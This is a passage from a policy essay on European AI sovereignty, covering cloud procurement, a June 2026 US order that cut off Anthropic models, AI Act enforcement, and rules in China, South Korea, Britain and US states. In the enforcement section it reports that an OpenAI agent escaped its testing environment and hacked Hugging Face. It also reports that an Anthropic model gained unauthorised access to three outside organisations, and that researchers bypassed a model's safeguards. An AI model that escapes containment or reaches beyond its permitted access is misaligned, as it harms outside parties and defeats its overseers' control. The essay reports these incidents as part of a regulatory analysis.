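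Customers make these purchases mostly because they fear losing access to American services, not because they want human-centred AI. Two EU laws add to the pressure. The Digital Operational Resilience Act makes banks examine their dependence on outside technology suppliers, and the NIS2 directive sets cybersecurity duties for essential services. These laws show that regulation can steer customers towards European suppliers. But they concern resilience and security, so they provide little evidence about the commercial value of the AI Act's duties to job applicants or patients.

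### American companies sell sovereignty too

Non-European companies can also benefit from this demand. S3NS, a joint venture between Google Cloud and the French defence company Thales, is a participant in the Commission's €180 million award, according to 凤凰网's *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. S3NS qualified through SecNumCloud, a demanding French security certificate. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026, with its own staff and management in the EU.

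S3NS is an attractive compromise for a ministry that wants to keep using familiar software. Thales controls the operation, but the technology comes from Google and would become outdated without Google's updates. *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) criticises the EU's sovereign cloud plans for leaving American companies a way to take part. Excluding them would give European providers more business, but customers would have fewer and probably weaker products.

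Euronews' *Can Europe's tech firms replace the US giants?* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament want public bodies to buy more European cloud services. A legal preference for these services would produce contracts, but it would also make sales a poorer measure of what customers want, because officials would be following an instruction.

### Would customers pay more?

A willingness to pay extra would be the clearest sign that customers value trust or sovereignty. No one seems to have published a measurement of this premium for European AI or cloud services. Measuring it would require comparing services that differ in little except who controls them. If a hospital paid €110,000 for storage from a European company when an equally good American service cost €100,000, the premium would be 10%. In practice, a higher European price could reflect the company's smaller scale, and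 a lower one could reflect fewer features, since the American service usually comes with more tools.

Governments that score bids for public contracts on price, quality and sovereignty could publish the scores, which would show how often a more expensive bid won because of its sovereignty score. Computer Weekly's *Europe's sovereignty ambitions stall at the procurement desk* (2026) treats such buying decisions as the real test of whether EU legislation changes anything.

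Byrne and colleagues are pessimistic about consumers, writing that Europeans have historically been unwilling to pay for software and have preferred free services, even when these put their privacy at risk. People who say in polls that privacy matters may still choose a free chatbot.

### Which models do Europeans choose?

No official statistics show how many European companies or governments use American, Chinese or European models. Eurostat asks companies how they use AI but not where their models come from. The available evidence suggests that Europeans mainly use American suppliers. The Next Web writes that European firms buy AI almost entirely from American clouds. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, more than a quarter of the population.

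Use of Chinese models is harder to measure, because a company can download an open-weight model and run it without telling anyone. Even the Swiss Apertus project used Alibaba's Qwen for part of its work. Many companies probably choose whatever works well and runs on their own computers.

European models have found buyers among customers for whom control matters most. France's armed forces ministry, for example, has a framework agreement with Mistral, which lets customers run its models on their own servers. For an army, this is a stronger selling point than compliance with the AI Act, because the Act exempts military systems. Mistral's revenue is growing quickly from a low base.

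### Health, factories and transport

Trust has a clearer commercial value where a mistake can injure someone. A hospital is not allowed to use diagnostic software that lacks the CE mark, and a car maker won't put a robot arm next to its workers without proof that the arm will stop when it touches someone. In these industries, the certificate is a condition of the sale. The World Economic Forum opinion article *Why targeting specific industry needs can make Europe an AI powerhouse* argues that Europe should concentrate on such uses because industrial AI already operates in controlled settings, under contracts and often within certified safety systems.

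In medicine, certification has made a new kind of product possible. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist, a task a hospital couldn't responsibly delegate to an unchecked program. Byrne and colleagues expect certified medical tools to sell better and say early certification may help European firms abroad, though they give no sales figures. But foreign companies can pass the same tests, and South Korea's Lunit also sells certified X-ray-reading software in Europe.

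European manufacturers have factories, customers and decades of data that a newcomer would struggle to obtain. The World Economic Forum article describes a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, that used AI, robots and digital twins (virtual copies of machines and processes) in more than 100 applications. Over four years its productivity rose by 69% and its energy use fell by 42%. The factory is Siemens's own showcase, and the figures don't separate the effect of AI from that of the robots. The same article cites a survey in which only about 20% of German companies used AI successfully in daily operations.

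A European company that succeeds in a certified industry may not stay in European hands. The Danish company Universal Robots pioneered robot arms that work safely beside people, but the American company Teradyne bought it in 2015. Soon afterwards, the Chinese appliance maker Midea took over Kuka, Germany's best-known robot maker.

Railways provide the best precedent for a European safety rule that helped exporters. The EU developed a common train control system, ETCS, to replace incompatible national ones, and countries such as India and Saudi Arabia now use it. European signalling companies such as Siemens and Alstom had the most experience with it. Like the GSM phone standard, ETCS specified exactly what manufacturers had to build and gave them a larger market. The AI Act's standards could do something similar for medical or industrial AI, but most are unfinished. Demand for certificates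 in these industries also comes mainly from older product-safety laws, and the 2026 amendment took machinery out of the Act's direct scope.

Being first to win regulatory approval does not guarantee customers, as Mercedes-Benz found with automated driving. In December 2021 it received German approval for a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in slow motorway traffic, the first approval under a new international rule. Nevada and California later approved the system too. But it worked only in limited conditions and cost several thousand euros, and few customers bought it. In early 2026 Mercedes left it out of the updated version of its most expensive saloon.

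## Can Europe enforce its rules on companies it depends on?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models and take their models off the European market. By early December it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about serious incidents but had not punished either company. Taking a model off the market, its harshest penalty, would also hurt the Europeans who use it. In June the American government had cut off those users in a single evening, for its own reasons. Europe therefore needs some AI capacity of its own to support its rules, but more as protection against the American government than against the companies, which have usually complied when they wanted to keep selling in Europe.

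### American law and European data

An American court can order an American company to hand over data that it stores in Europe. In 2013, US prosecutors demanded a customer's emails from Microsoft, which kept them in a data centre in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and the case reached the Supreme Court. Congress settled the question in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to produce data they control wherever the servers are. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant, and the Supreme Court dropped the case.

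The GDPR generally requires an international agreement behind a foreign court's order to hand over personal data, so a company can face conflicting legal duties. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said under oath that he couldn't, but that no such transfer had ever happened. American authorities have the legal power to demand a European government's data, but they are not known to have done so.

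Encryption protects stored files if the customer keeps the key. It helps less with AI, because a model normally needs readable text. A ministry that asks a chatbot in an American cloud to summarise a letter has to let the cloud's computers read it.

### Chips, accounts and tariffs

The United States also planned to ration AI chips within the EU. In January 2025, just before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department published a rule that let ten EU countries, including France and Germany, buy advanced chips almost freely. It would have limited each of the other 17 to roughly 50,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 until 2027, unless buyers obtained special authorisation. The EU now wants a medium-sized gigafactory to have 75,000 chips, so a single one in Poland would have exceeded the country's limit. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

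An official in Europe has already lost access to an American technology service. In February 2025 Donald Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and Khan lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court as a whole. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German alternative. An order to cut off a country's hospitals or ministries from email and cloud storage would go much further, and remains hypothetical.

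Trump has repeatedly threatened tariffs over digital rules. In August 2025 he promised extra tariffs and limits on access to American chips for countries whose digital taxes or laws he considered discriminatory. The European Commission still fined Google €2.95 billion in September for abusing its power in online advertising, and Elon Musk's X €120 million in December. The US Trade Representative then named European companies, including SAP and Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in return. None of these threats had led to a tariff by the end of 2025, but the United States had barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms.

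Such threats can work on a more dependent country. Canada scrapped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, while the EU sends about a fifth.

### The June 2026 cut-off

The clearest case of lost access involves AI itself. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, for a small number of organisations that defend computer networks, had fewer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government order received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

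Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the later dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Fable 5 in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Available |
| 12 June | The US government issues its order, and Anthropic switches both models off | Unavailable |
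| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations | Unavailable |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls | Unavailable |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | Available |

Europeans therefore lost Fable 5 for less than three weeks. Anthropic announced on 1 July that Mythos 5 was back too, but did not list the foreign organisations that had regained it. American organisations regained access first, because the Commerce Department initially cleared Mythos 5 only for "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported.

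The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested older, weaker models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the government withdrew a product worldwide over something many other products could do. The government gave no specific explanation in its letter.

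The law professor Anu Bradford writes in *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (Bradford, 2026) that the order revealed how extremely damaging Europe's dependence is, because many European companies were already starting to rely on the technology. This overstates the immediate damage, since Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. An order covering all American models would be far more harmful if companies had spent years building their work around them.

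*Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's own cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access to Mythos while companies such as Cisco kept an earlier preview version. This was a more serious loss because an agency that helps protect European networks can't easily replace the best tool for finding security flaws with an average chatbot.

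OpenAI also limited access to a model after a request from the US government, releasing GPT-5.6 in late June only to a small group of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the June order an escalation in the use of export controls. But Washington cited security concerns and made no known demand about European rules. The order shows that the United States can cut off a frontier model, but using that power to stop the Commission from enforcing the AI Act is still only a possibility.

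### Austria's invitation

On 28 June, two days before the controls ended, Austria urged the EU to consider hosting Anthropic. A state secretary proposed this in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, according to The News International's *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (2026). The aim was to keep Europe connected to major AI innovations, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026).

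Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, notes that Austria was presenting European law as an attraction, which reversed a familiar criticism. The point has some merit. The EU also changed its AI rules late, amending the high-risk dates six days before the deadline, but the change followed months of public legislative work and gave companies more time. Anthropic, by contrast, had to switch off its best product on the evening it received a letter. The company wants governments to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair legal process.

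But legal stability doesn't solve the practical problems. Toma points out that a company that moved to Europe would still depend on American chips and cloud services, which the US government could use to put pressure on it. The order of 12 June also barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the models. Under such an order, sending the model's parameters to Vienna would have been a forbidden export.

Europe also doesn't have enough computing power. At €2 per chip-hour, a year's use of the entire JUPITER supercomputer would be worth about €420 million, or 7% of what Anthropic spent on computing in 2025.

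The German-language report *Österreich will Anthropic in die EU locken* (2026) gave Austria a low chance of attracting Anthropic to the EU, and events have supported this. To end the dispute, Anthropic moved closer to the American government, promising officials expanded early access to its most capable new models, along with computing power and staff for joint research. Austria could more realistically try to attract a research office or persuade Anthropic to run more of its models in European data centres. Europe would gain jobs and experience, but an American export order could still apply.

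### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) described this as the end of the companies' grace period. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

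The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their stricter duties. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative before August, but by the time of the requests it expected companies to have their documents ready. A provider can be fined just for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers.

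Two incidents from the summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office judged insufficient. Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they can't escape.

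On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It has not used any of these powers so far, though four months is not long for a case of this kind. On 6 December it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and formal investigations could open before the end of the month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Civil society groups have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

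The Commission may also lack the legal power to act on these incidents. The AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on sale, and lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that this exemption covers escapes from a laboratory. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. The Commission could reply that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though it is unclear whether an accidental escape counts as such a test. It could also argue that the Act requires providers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks that arise during development. Either argument would be easier to make about a model already on sale in the EU, but the Commission declined to say which versions were available there.

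If the lawyers are right, the gap is in the law, so the EU could close it by amending the Act, but European chips and data centres wouldn't help.

Europe also needs more expertise to enforce its rules. Before its new powers took effect, the AI Office had 140 staff, including 40 working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. They have to assess models from several of the world's richest companies. A panel of 60 independent experts advises them and held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission. The panel is a sensible way to borrow knowledge, but its members have other jobs. More evaluators, with enough computing to run their own tests, would improve enforcement at a tiny fraction of the cost of a European frontier model.

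### Whom would a recall hurt?

Fines alone may not change much. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If it took in that much every quarter, the maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.2 billion, or about ten days of its third-quarter adjusted operating loss. Investors who already accept such losses might treat a fine as another expense.

Taking a model off the market is a much stronger threat, but doing so also harms Europe. Suppose a Dutch insurer uses one American model to sort claims, and the Commission withdraws that model because its maker hid a serious security failure. The insurer has done nothing wrong, but it loses the model as suddenly as it would have under the June export order. If its staff can switch to another model within a week, the Commission can act without much disruption, but if the switch takes a year, the insurer will lobby the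 Commission to leave the model alone.

European enforcement depends more on having several good models to choose from than on having a European one. The Commission can credibly threaten one American developer while its American rivals are still available. A rule that all of them refused to follow would be much harder to enforce. An open-weight model on European servers makes the threat more credible in both cases, even if it is somewhat worse than the American models.

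The Commission could usually respond to a violation by demanding a specific fix, rather than ignoring it or withdrawing the model completely. Italy's data protection authority demanded changes to ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI changed the product to return to the Italian market after four weeks.

### Are 450 million consumers enough?

Some people think Europe already has enough leverage because companies want access to its market. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI and Anthropic have since signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and answered the AI Office's questions, although neither needs European computing to run its models.

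The economics of AI partly support this view. A developer pays for training whether or not it sells in Europe. In the earlier example, each customer paid €30 a year and cost €10 to serve, so a developer that left 100 million European customers would lose €2 billion a year. But this is true only if the developer has enough chips for everyone. If it is short of computing capacity and has customers waiting elsewhere, it can sell them the capacity that Europeans would have used, so it loses much less by leaving. Losing the European market is therefore a weaker threat to an AI developer than to a social network.

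Europe's market power has no direct effect on the American government. Anthropic wanted to keep selling Fable 5 to Europeans after 12 June but couldn't. Losing European customers can make an export ban more expensive for American companies, which may then lobby against it. But a president who sees a security threat may ignore them.

In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen set out a vision of Europe shaping the AI race, which Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) treated as a pledge to curtail AI. Members of the European Parliament had mixed reactions, and sceptics noted that most leading developers are outside Europe. The EU can still set conditions for any model sold in Europe, wherever it was developed. But it can't stop a company from training a dangerous model in Texas and keeping it there, so it would need agreements with the United States and China to slow the race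 worldwide.

### Full, selective or hybrid sovereignty

Full independence would in principle protect Europe from every kind of pressure described above. But it would cost an estimated €300 billion over ten years, or €30 billion a year, which is more than all private investment in European AI companies in 2025. Europe would remain dependent while it built its own capacity. It would also have to make the most advanced chips itself, which no European factory can do.

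Bradford proposes selective sovereignty, a middle way between pursuing unattainable total independence and accepting subordination. Her view carries particular weight because she coined the term "Brussels effect" and now argues that Europe needs its own technology as well as rules.

Deciding what to secure first is hard, and one sensible test is how quickly a loss would hurt. A halt to American chip sales would cause damage over several years, but if an American cloud company closed a bank's account, the bank could be in trouble within hours. By this test, Europe should start with servers under European control and models it can run on them. A chip factory would take longer to build, and it would protect against a slower danger.

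The hybrid approach reserves sovereign AI for critical work and lets companies and researchers buy what they like. Simpson quotes a warning from a study for the European Parliament that reliance on foreign infrastructure makes the EU "inherently vulnerable to geopolitically driven coercion". Under a hybrid policy, a hospital could use the best American model on ordinary days and keep an open-weight model on its own servers for emergencies. The hospital would have to practise switching to the backup, since an untested one may fail when staff need it.

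A hybrid policy is affordable and would have dealt with most of what happened in June. But a foreign government that wanted to change European law could spare hospitals and cut off car makers, banks and accountants, whose complaints would reach national governments within days. The policy therefore protects lives better than it protects political independence. It also works poorly for an agency like ENISA, whose critical task may require a frontier model. Europe would need either guaranteed access to foreign models or a developer of its own that could keep up in cybersecurity.

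### ASML's machines as a threat

Europe's strongest leverage is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to make Nvidia's processors. The strategy backed by Aghion and Vestager relies on that leverage to secure access to frontier AI.

The Netherlands has already used this power, though at American urging and against China. In 2018 it licensed ASML to sell an extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer, but after American pressure it let the licence expire in 2019, before delivery. In 2023 it also began to restrict some older types. This record shows how much influence Washington has over Dutch export decisions. Either Europe or the United States could stop ASML from producing extreme ultraviolet machines, its most valuable product. The United States could do so by blocking exports of their light sources, which ASML makes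 in San Diego.

A European ban would also work slowly, whereas an American order can switch off a model in an evening. Chip factories could keep using the machines they have, although they would eventually need ASML's spare parts and engineers. The first factories affected would include TSMC's in Taiwan, which also supply Europe. The ban would hurt Mistral too if it left ASML, one of Mistral's largest shareholders, with less money to invest.

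For these reasons, the machines are more useful in negotiations than in a fight. Europe could offer reliable deliveries in return for a written promise that European customers will keep their access to American models, or at least get several months' warning before losing it. A government can break such a promise in an emergency, but even a month's notice would have given ENISA time to prepare.

### Who would lose more from retaliation?

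In 2024 the EU sold about €532 billion of goods to the United States and bought about €333 billion. In services the EU bought about €148 billion more than it sold. American tariffs on goods would therefore hit a larger flow of trade than European ones, while European restrictions on services would hit American companies harder. Those restrictions would hurt Europeans too, because they can't quickly replace many of the services, such as cloud computing.

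Even a small tariff could cost more than the fine in an AI Act case. An extra tariff of one percentage point on €532 billion of goods would come to €5.3 billion a year, several times the maximum fine for OpenAI in the example above. American importers would pay part of it, but a German car exporter would still have good reason to ask the Commission whether the fine was worthwhile.

A recent dispute with China shows how quickly retaliation can work. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in the Netherlands, because it feared the company would move technology and production abroad. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. The chips were simple and cheap, but car makers warned within weeks that their production could stop, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

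The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023 allows it to answer economic pressure with tariffs, limits on services or exclusion from public contracts, but the EU did not use it against the American threats of 2025. At least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must first agree that coercion is taking place. Germany sells many cars to the United States, and Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several American technology companies, so both could lose a great deal by voting yes.

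## Have other countries combined AI rules with AI capability?

China makes companies test and register chatbots before the public can use them, yet its developers publish the world's strongest open-weight models. South Korea also has an AI law, and in August 2026 it had the best model outside the United States and China. Binding rules therefore don't prevent a country from building strong AI. Britain has no general AI law and attracts somewhat more AI investment per person than France or Germany, but far less than the United States. These countries also differ in money, talent, chips and protection from foreign competition, so comparing them can't show how much rules hold back AI development.

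### What China requires

In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) counts more than half a dozen binding Chinese AI regulations and calls them the world's most burdensome. The most important is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect in August 2023. The measures cover services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public and, like the AI Act, exempt research.

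A company whose service could influence public opinion must assess the service's safety and register it. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the company files its algorithm with the national internet regulator and the generative service with the regulator's provincial office.

A Chinese standards committee turned the law into specific tests in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The document lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, age discrimination and copyright infringement. A company that wanted to launch a chatbot had to take these steps:

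1. Check every source of training data and reject any in which more than 5% of the material was illegal or "unhealthy". Pages that blocked crawlers through robots.txt were also off limits.
2. Inspect at least 4,000 random samples of the data by hand. At least 96% had to be free of the 31 risks.
3. Put at least 1,000 test questions to the model. At least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable.
4. Ask 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. It had to refuse at least 285 of the first group and no more than 15 of the second.

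The second group in step 4 included questions about China's political system and history, so a company couldn't pass with a model that refused to discuss China at all. A model could give 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions and still pass.

In China, a company that builds a service for the public on someone else's model must choose one that is already registered. The regulator can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. These provisions protect Chinese developers from American competition. The AI Act doesn't protect European developers in this way, since a start-up in Lyon can build its chatbot on any model legally on sale in the EU.

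### Different aims

China's AI rules mainly govern the content AI presents to the public, while Europe's strictest requirements concern decisions about individuals. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified information control as a central goal of China's three most important AI regulations.

The two approaches treat the same products very differently. The EU classifies software that an employer uses internally to rank job applicants as high-risk. Because this software isn't a service to the public, the Chinese measures don't cover it, though China's privacy law may. A chatbot that answers students' questions about modern history needs extensive political testing in China, while in the EU its provider mainly has to tell students they are talking to a machine.

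The Chinese measures partly overlap with Europe's, since they also prohibit discrimination, protect personal data and require labels on generated images and video. China has since turned to harms that Europeans worry about too. According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026), draft rules from December 2025 would stop companies from designing companion chatbots to replace social contact. The draft would also require companies to train those chatbots only on government-approved information. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (2026), Singer and Sheehan expected the draft to add significantly to companies' compliance work.

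China is therefore an example of heavy compliance work coexisting with sovereign capacity, but not of human-centred AI doing so. The example is still relevant to Europe because critics of the AI Act object mostly to the compliance work.

### Did the rules slow Chinese developers?

China's AI rules slowed or deterred some companies at first. Sheehan reports that some waited months for approval, while others gave up on generative AI and moved into industrial uses. In its 2026 share offering, the model developer Zhipu warned investors that complying with the rules was a substantial burden and that it might not always satisfy regulators.

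But China's best models were far behind American ones when the rules took effect in 2023, and had largely caught up by early 2025. Sheehan doesn't credit the rules for this. He thinks capital, researchers and computing power matter much more than policy, and uses the same factors to explain why American companies have since regained some of their lead.

The number of registered services has also grown quickly. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports that China had registered 64 by December 2023 and 302 a year later. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, plus 955 applications that use a registered model, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Many companies can evidently get approval. However, the totals leave out companies that never applied, and one excellent model matters more to a country's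 position than hundreds of ordinary chatbots.

Regulators also softened rules that threatened to do serious damage. The first draft, in 2023, would have required all training data to comply with censorship rules. The New York Times says this would have set companies back by months. The final version focused on what the public could see, although the 2024 tests brought back some checks on training data.

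David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, draws the opposite lesson for the United States. He said in June 2026 that America was only six to nine months ahead of China and could lose the race if it created a licensing agency for AI, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. China's early experience partly supports him. A three-month approval process would use up a third to a half of that lead. The delay would matter much less to a country that is trying to catch up or mainly wants its hospitals and factories to use AI.

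### South Korea's law

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. It is the closest foreign relative of the EU's AI Act. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, divides it into three tracks:

- Transparency: companies must tell users about generative or high-impact AI and label realistic synthetic content.
- Safety: developers of very large models must identify, assess and reduce risks.
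- High-impact AI: companies that use AI in sensitive areas, such as credit scoring, need risk management, explanations, human oversight and records.

The safety track starts at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, ten times the EU's threshold. Whether it applies also depends on the model's technology and its likely effect on people's rights. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative.

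South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, while the AI Act's is €35 million or more. For breaches of the high-impact rules, a company is fined only if it ignores an order to correct the problem, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026). The government has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally postpone investigations and fines unless a case involves serious harm, such as a death. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, calls the law more flexible than the EU's.

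Korean companies still complained. In a December 2025 survey of 101 AI start-ups, 98% said they weren't ready to comply, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026). As in Europe, companies objected that the definition of "high-impact" is unclear and that small firms aren't exempt. Civil society groups objected that the law does too little for victims. For example, it would require a label on a sexual deepfake but wouldn't ban it, although another Korean law punishes people who make such images.

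With small fines and little enforcement so far, Korea can't show what a strictly applied AI law would do to its industry.

### South Korea's national models

In June 2025 the South Korean government launched a competition to build a Korean model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's best. It chose five teams, lent them chips and planned to eliminate the weakest in stages. It eliminated two teams in January 2026, including one led by the internet company Naver, and the start-up Motif Technologies later joined the competition.

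The government announced the second round's results in August. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives the four models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests:

| Team | Index score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Motif | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | Advanced |

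The model with the highest benchmark scores lost because benchmarks counted for only 40 of 100 points. Experts and users awarded the rest, and the ministry said Motif's model was less usable. This scoring may be reasonable for choosing a model for Korean offices, but it is odd if the aim is to find a challenger to OpenAI.

Motif's model ranked tenth in the world on the index, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). It was the best model from outside the United States and China, so it ranked ahead of every Mistral model. South Korea has about 52 million people, compared with the EU's 450 million.

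The state's support was generous by European standards but modest by American ones. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026) reports that the three remaining teams are getting about 1,000 Nvidia chips each for six months, at a total cost of about 120 billion won ($89 million). Each team's share is worth about €25 million, more than Germany's entire grant for Soofi S.

These chips are also why the law's safety track has little effect on the national models. If each chip were twice as fast as those in the earlier examples, a team that spent all six months on a single training run would reach about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is an eighth of the Korean threshold but above the EU's.

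By September the Korean government doubted its own plan. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports the science minister's warning that countries without frontier AI could fall much further behind. Officials now want a second programme with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment. Most of the money would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, and 800 billion won would go on training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Companies would have to match the state's contribution, and the public would receive a share of any profits.

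Even the combined $7 billion is less than half of what OpenAI spent on computing in 2025. The deputy minister in charge said that matching American companies was unrealistic and that Korea could aim for the level of China's top open models instead (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). Parliament still had to approve the budget, and the government planned to choose the companies in February 2027 at the earliest.

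Running two programmes could waste money. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes a professor who expects companies and public bodies to drop the existing national models once a Korean frontier model appears. The minister replies that many industries need cheaper, specialised AI. Both may be right, but neither the professor, the minister nor the officials who changed the plan cited the AI Basic Act as a reason for the change. They pointed to the speed and scale of foreign competition, especially after Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in April 2026.

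### Britain's lighter rules

Britain leaves AI mostly to existing regulators, such as those for finance and medicines. In 2025 it also loosened parts of its own version of the GDPR, which it had kept after leaving the EU.

Besides its higher investment per person, Britain has more new AI companies for its size than France or Germany, according to Stanford HAI, but much less public computing than Germany:

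| Measure | Britain | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment per person, 2025 | $85 | $64 | $47 |
| Newly funded AI companies per million people, 2013–2023 | About 11 | About 6 | About 4 |
| Chips in the main public AI supercomputer, per million people | About 80 | About 20 | About 290 |

The last row compares Isambard-AI in Bristol, Jean Zay near Paris and JUPITER, which the EU helped pay for. The row leaves out private data centres, so it is a poor guide to how much computing British or French companies can buy.

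Britain's lead in new companies is hard to attribute to its lack of an AI law. The country was subject to EU law for most of those eleven years, and the AI Act didn't exist until 2024. London's investors, English-speaking workforce and universities are more likely explanations.

Britain also has less sovereign capacity than its talent suggests. Google DeepMind, its most important AI laboratory, belongs to Alphabet, an American company. An American export order like the one in June 2026 could bar DeepMind's British researchers from models they helped to build. Europe's leading independent model developer, Mistral, is based in France, where the AI Act applies, and no British-owned company develops general-purpose language models on its scale.

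### American state laws

The United States has no general federal AI law. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary pre-release testing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order explicitly authorises no mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, so developers had little certainty even without a licensing law.

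Three US states have passed binding rules for the largest AI developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

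These duties resemble the AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk, and the Illinois audits go beyond those rules. But the AI Act also requires a copyright policy and a summary of training data, regulates uses such as hiring, and carries much larger penalties.

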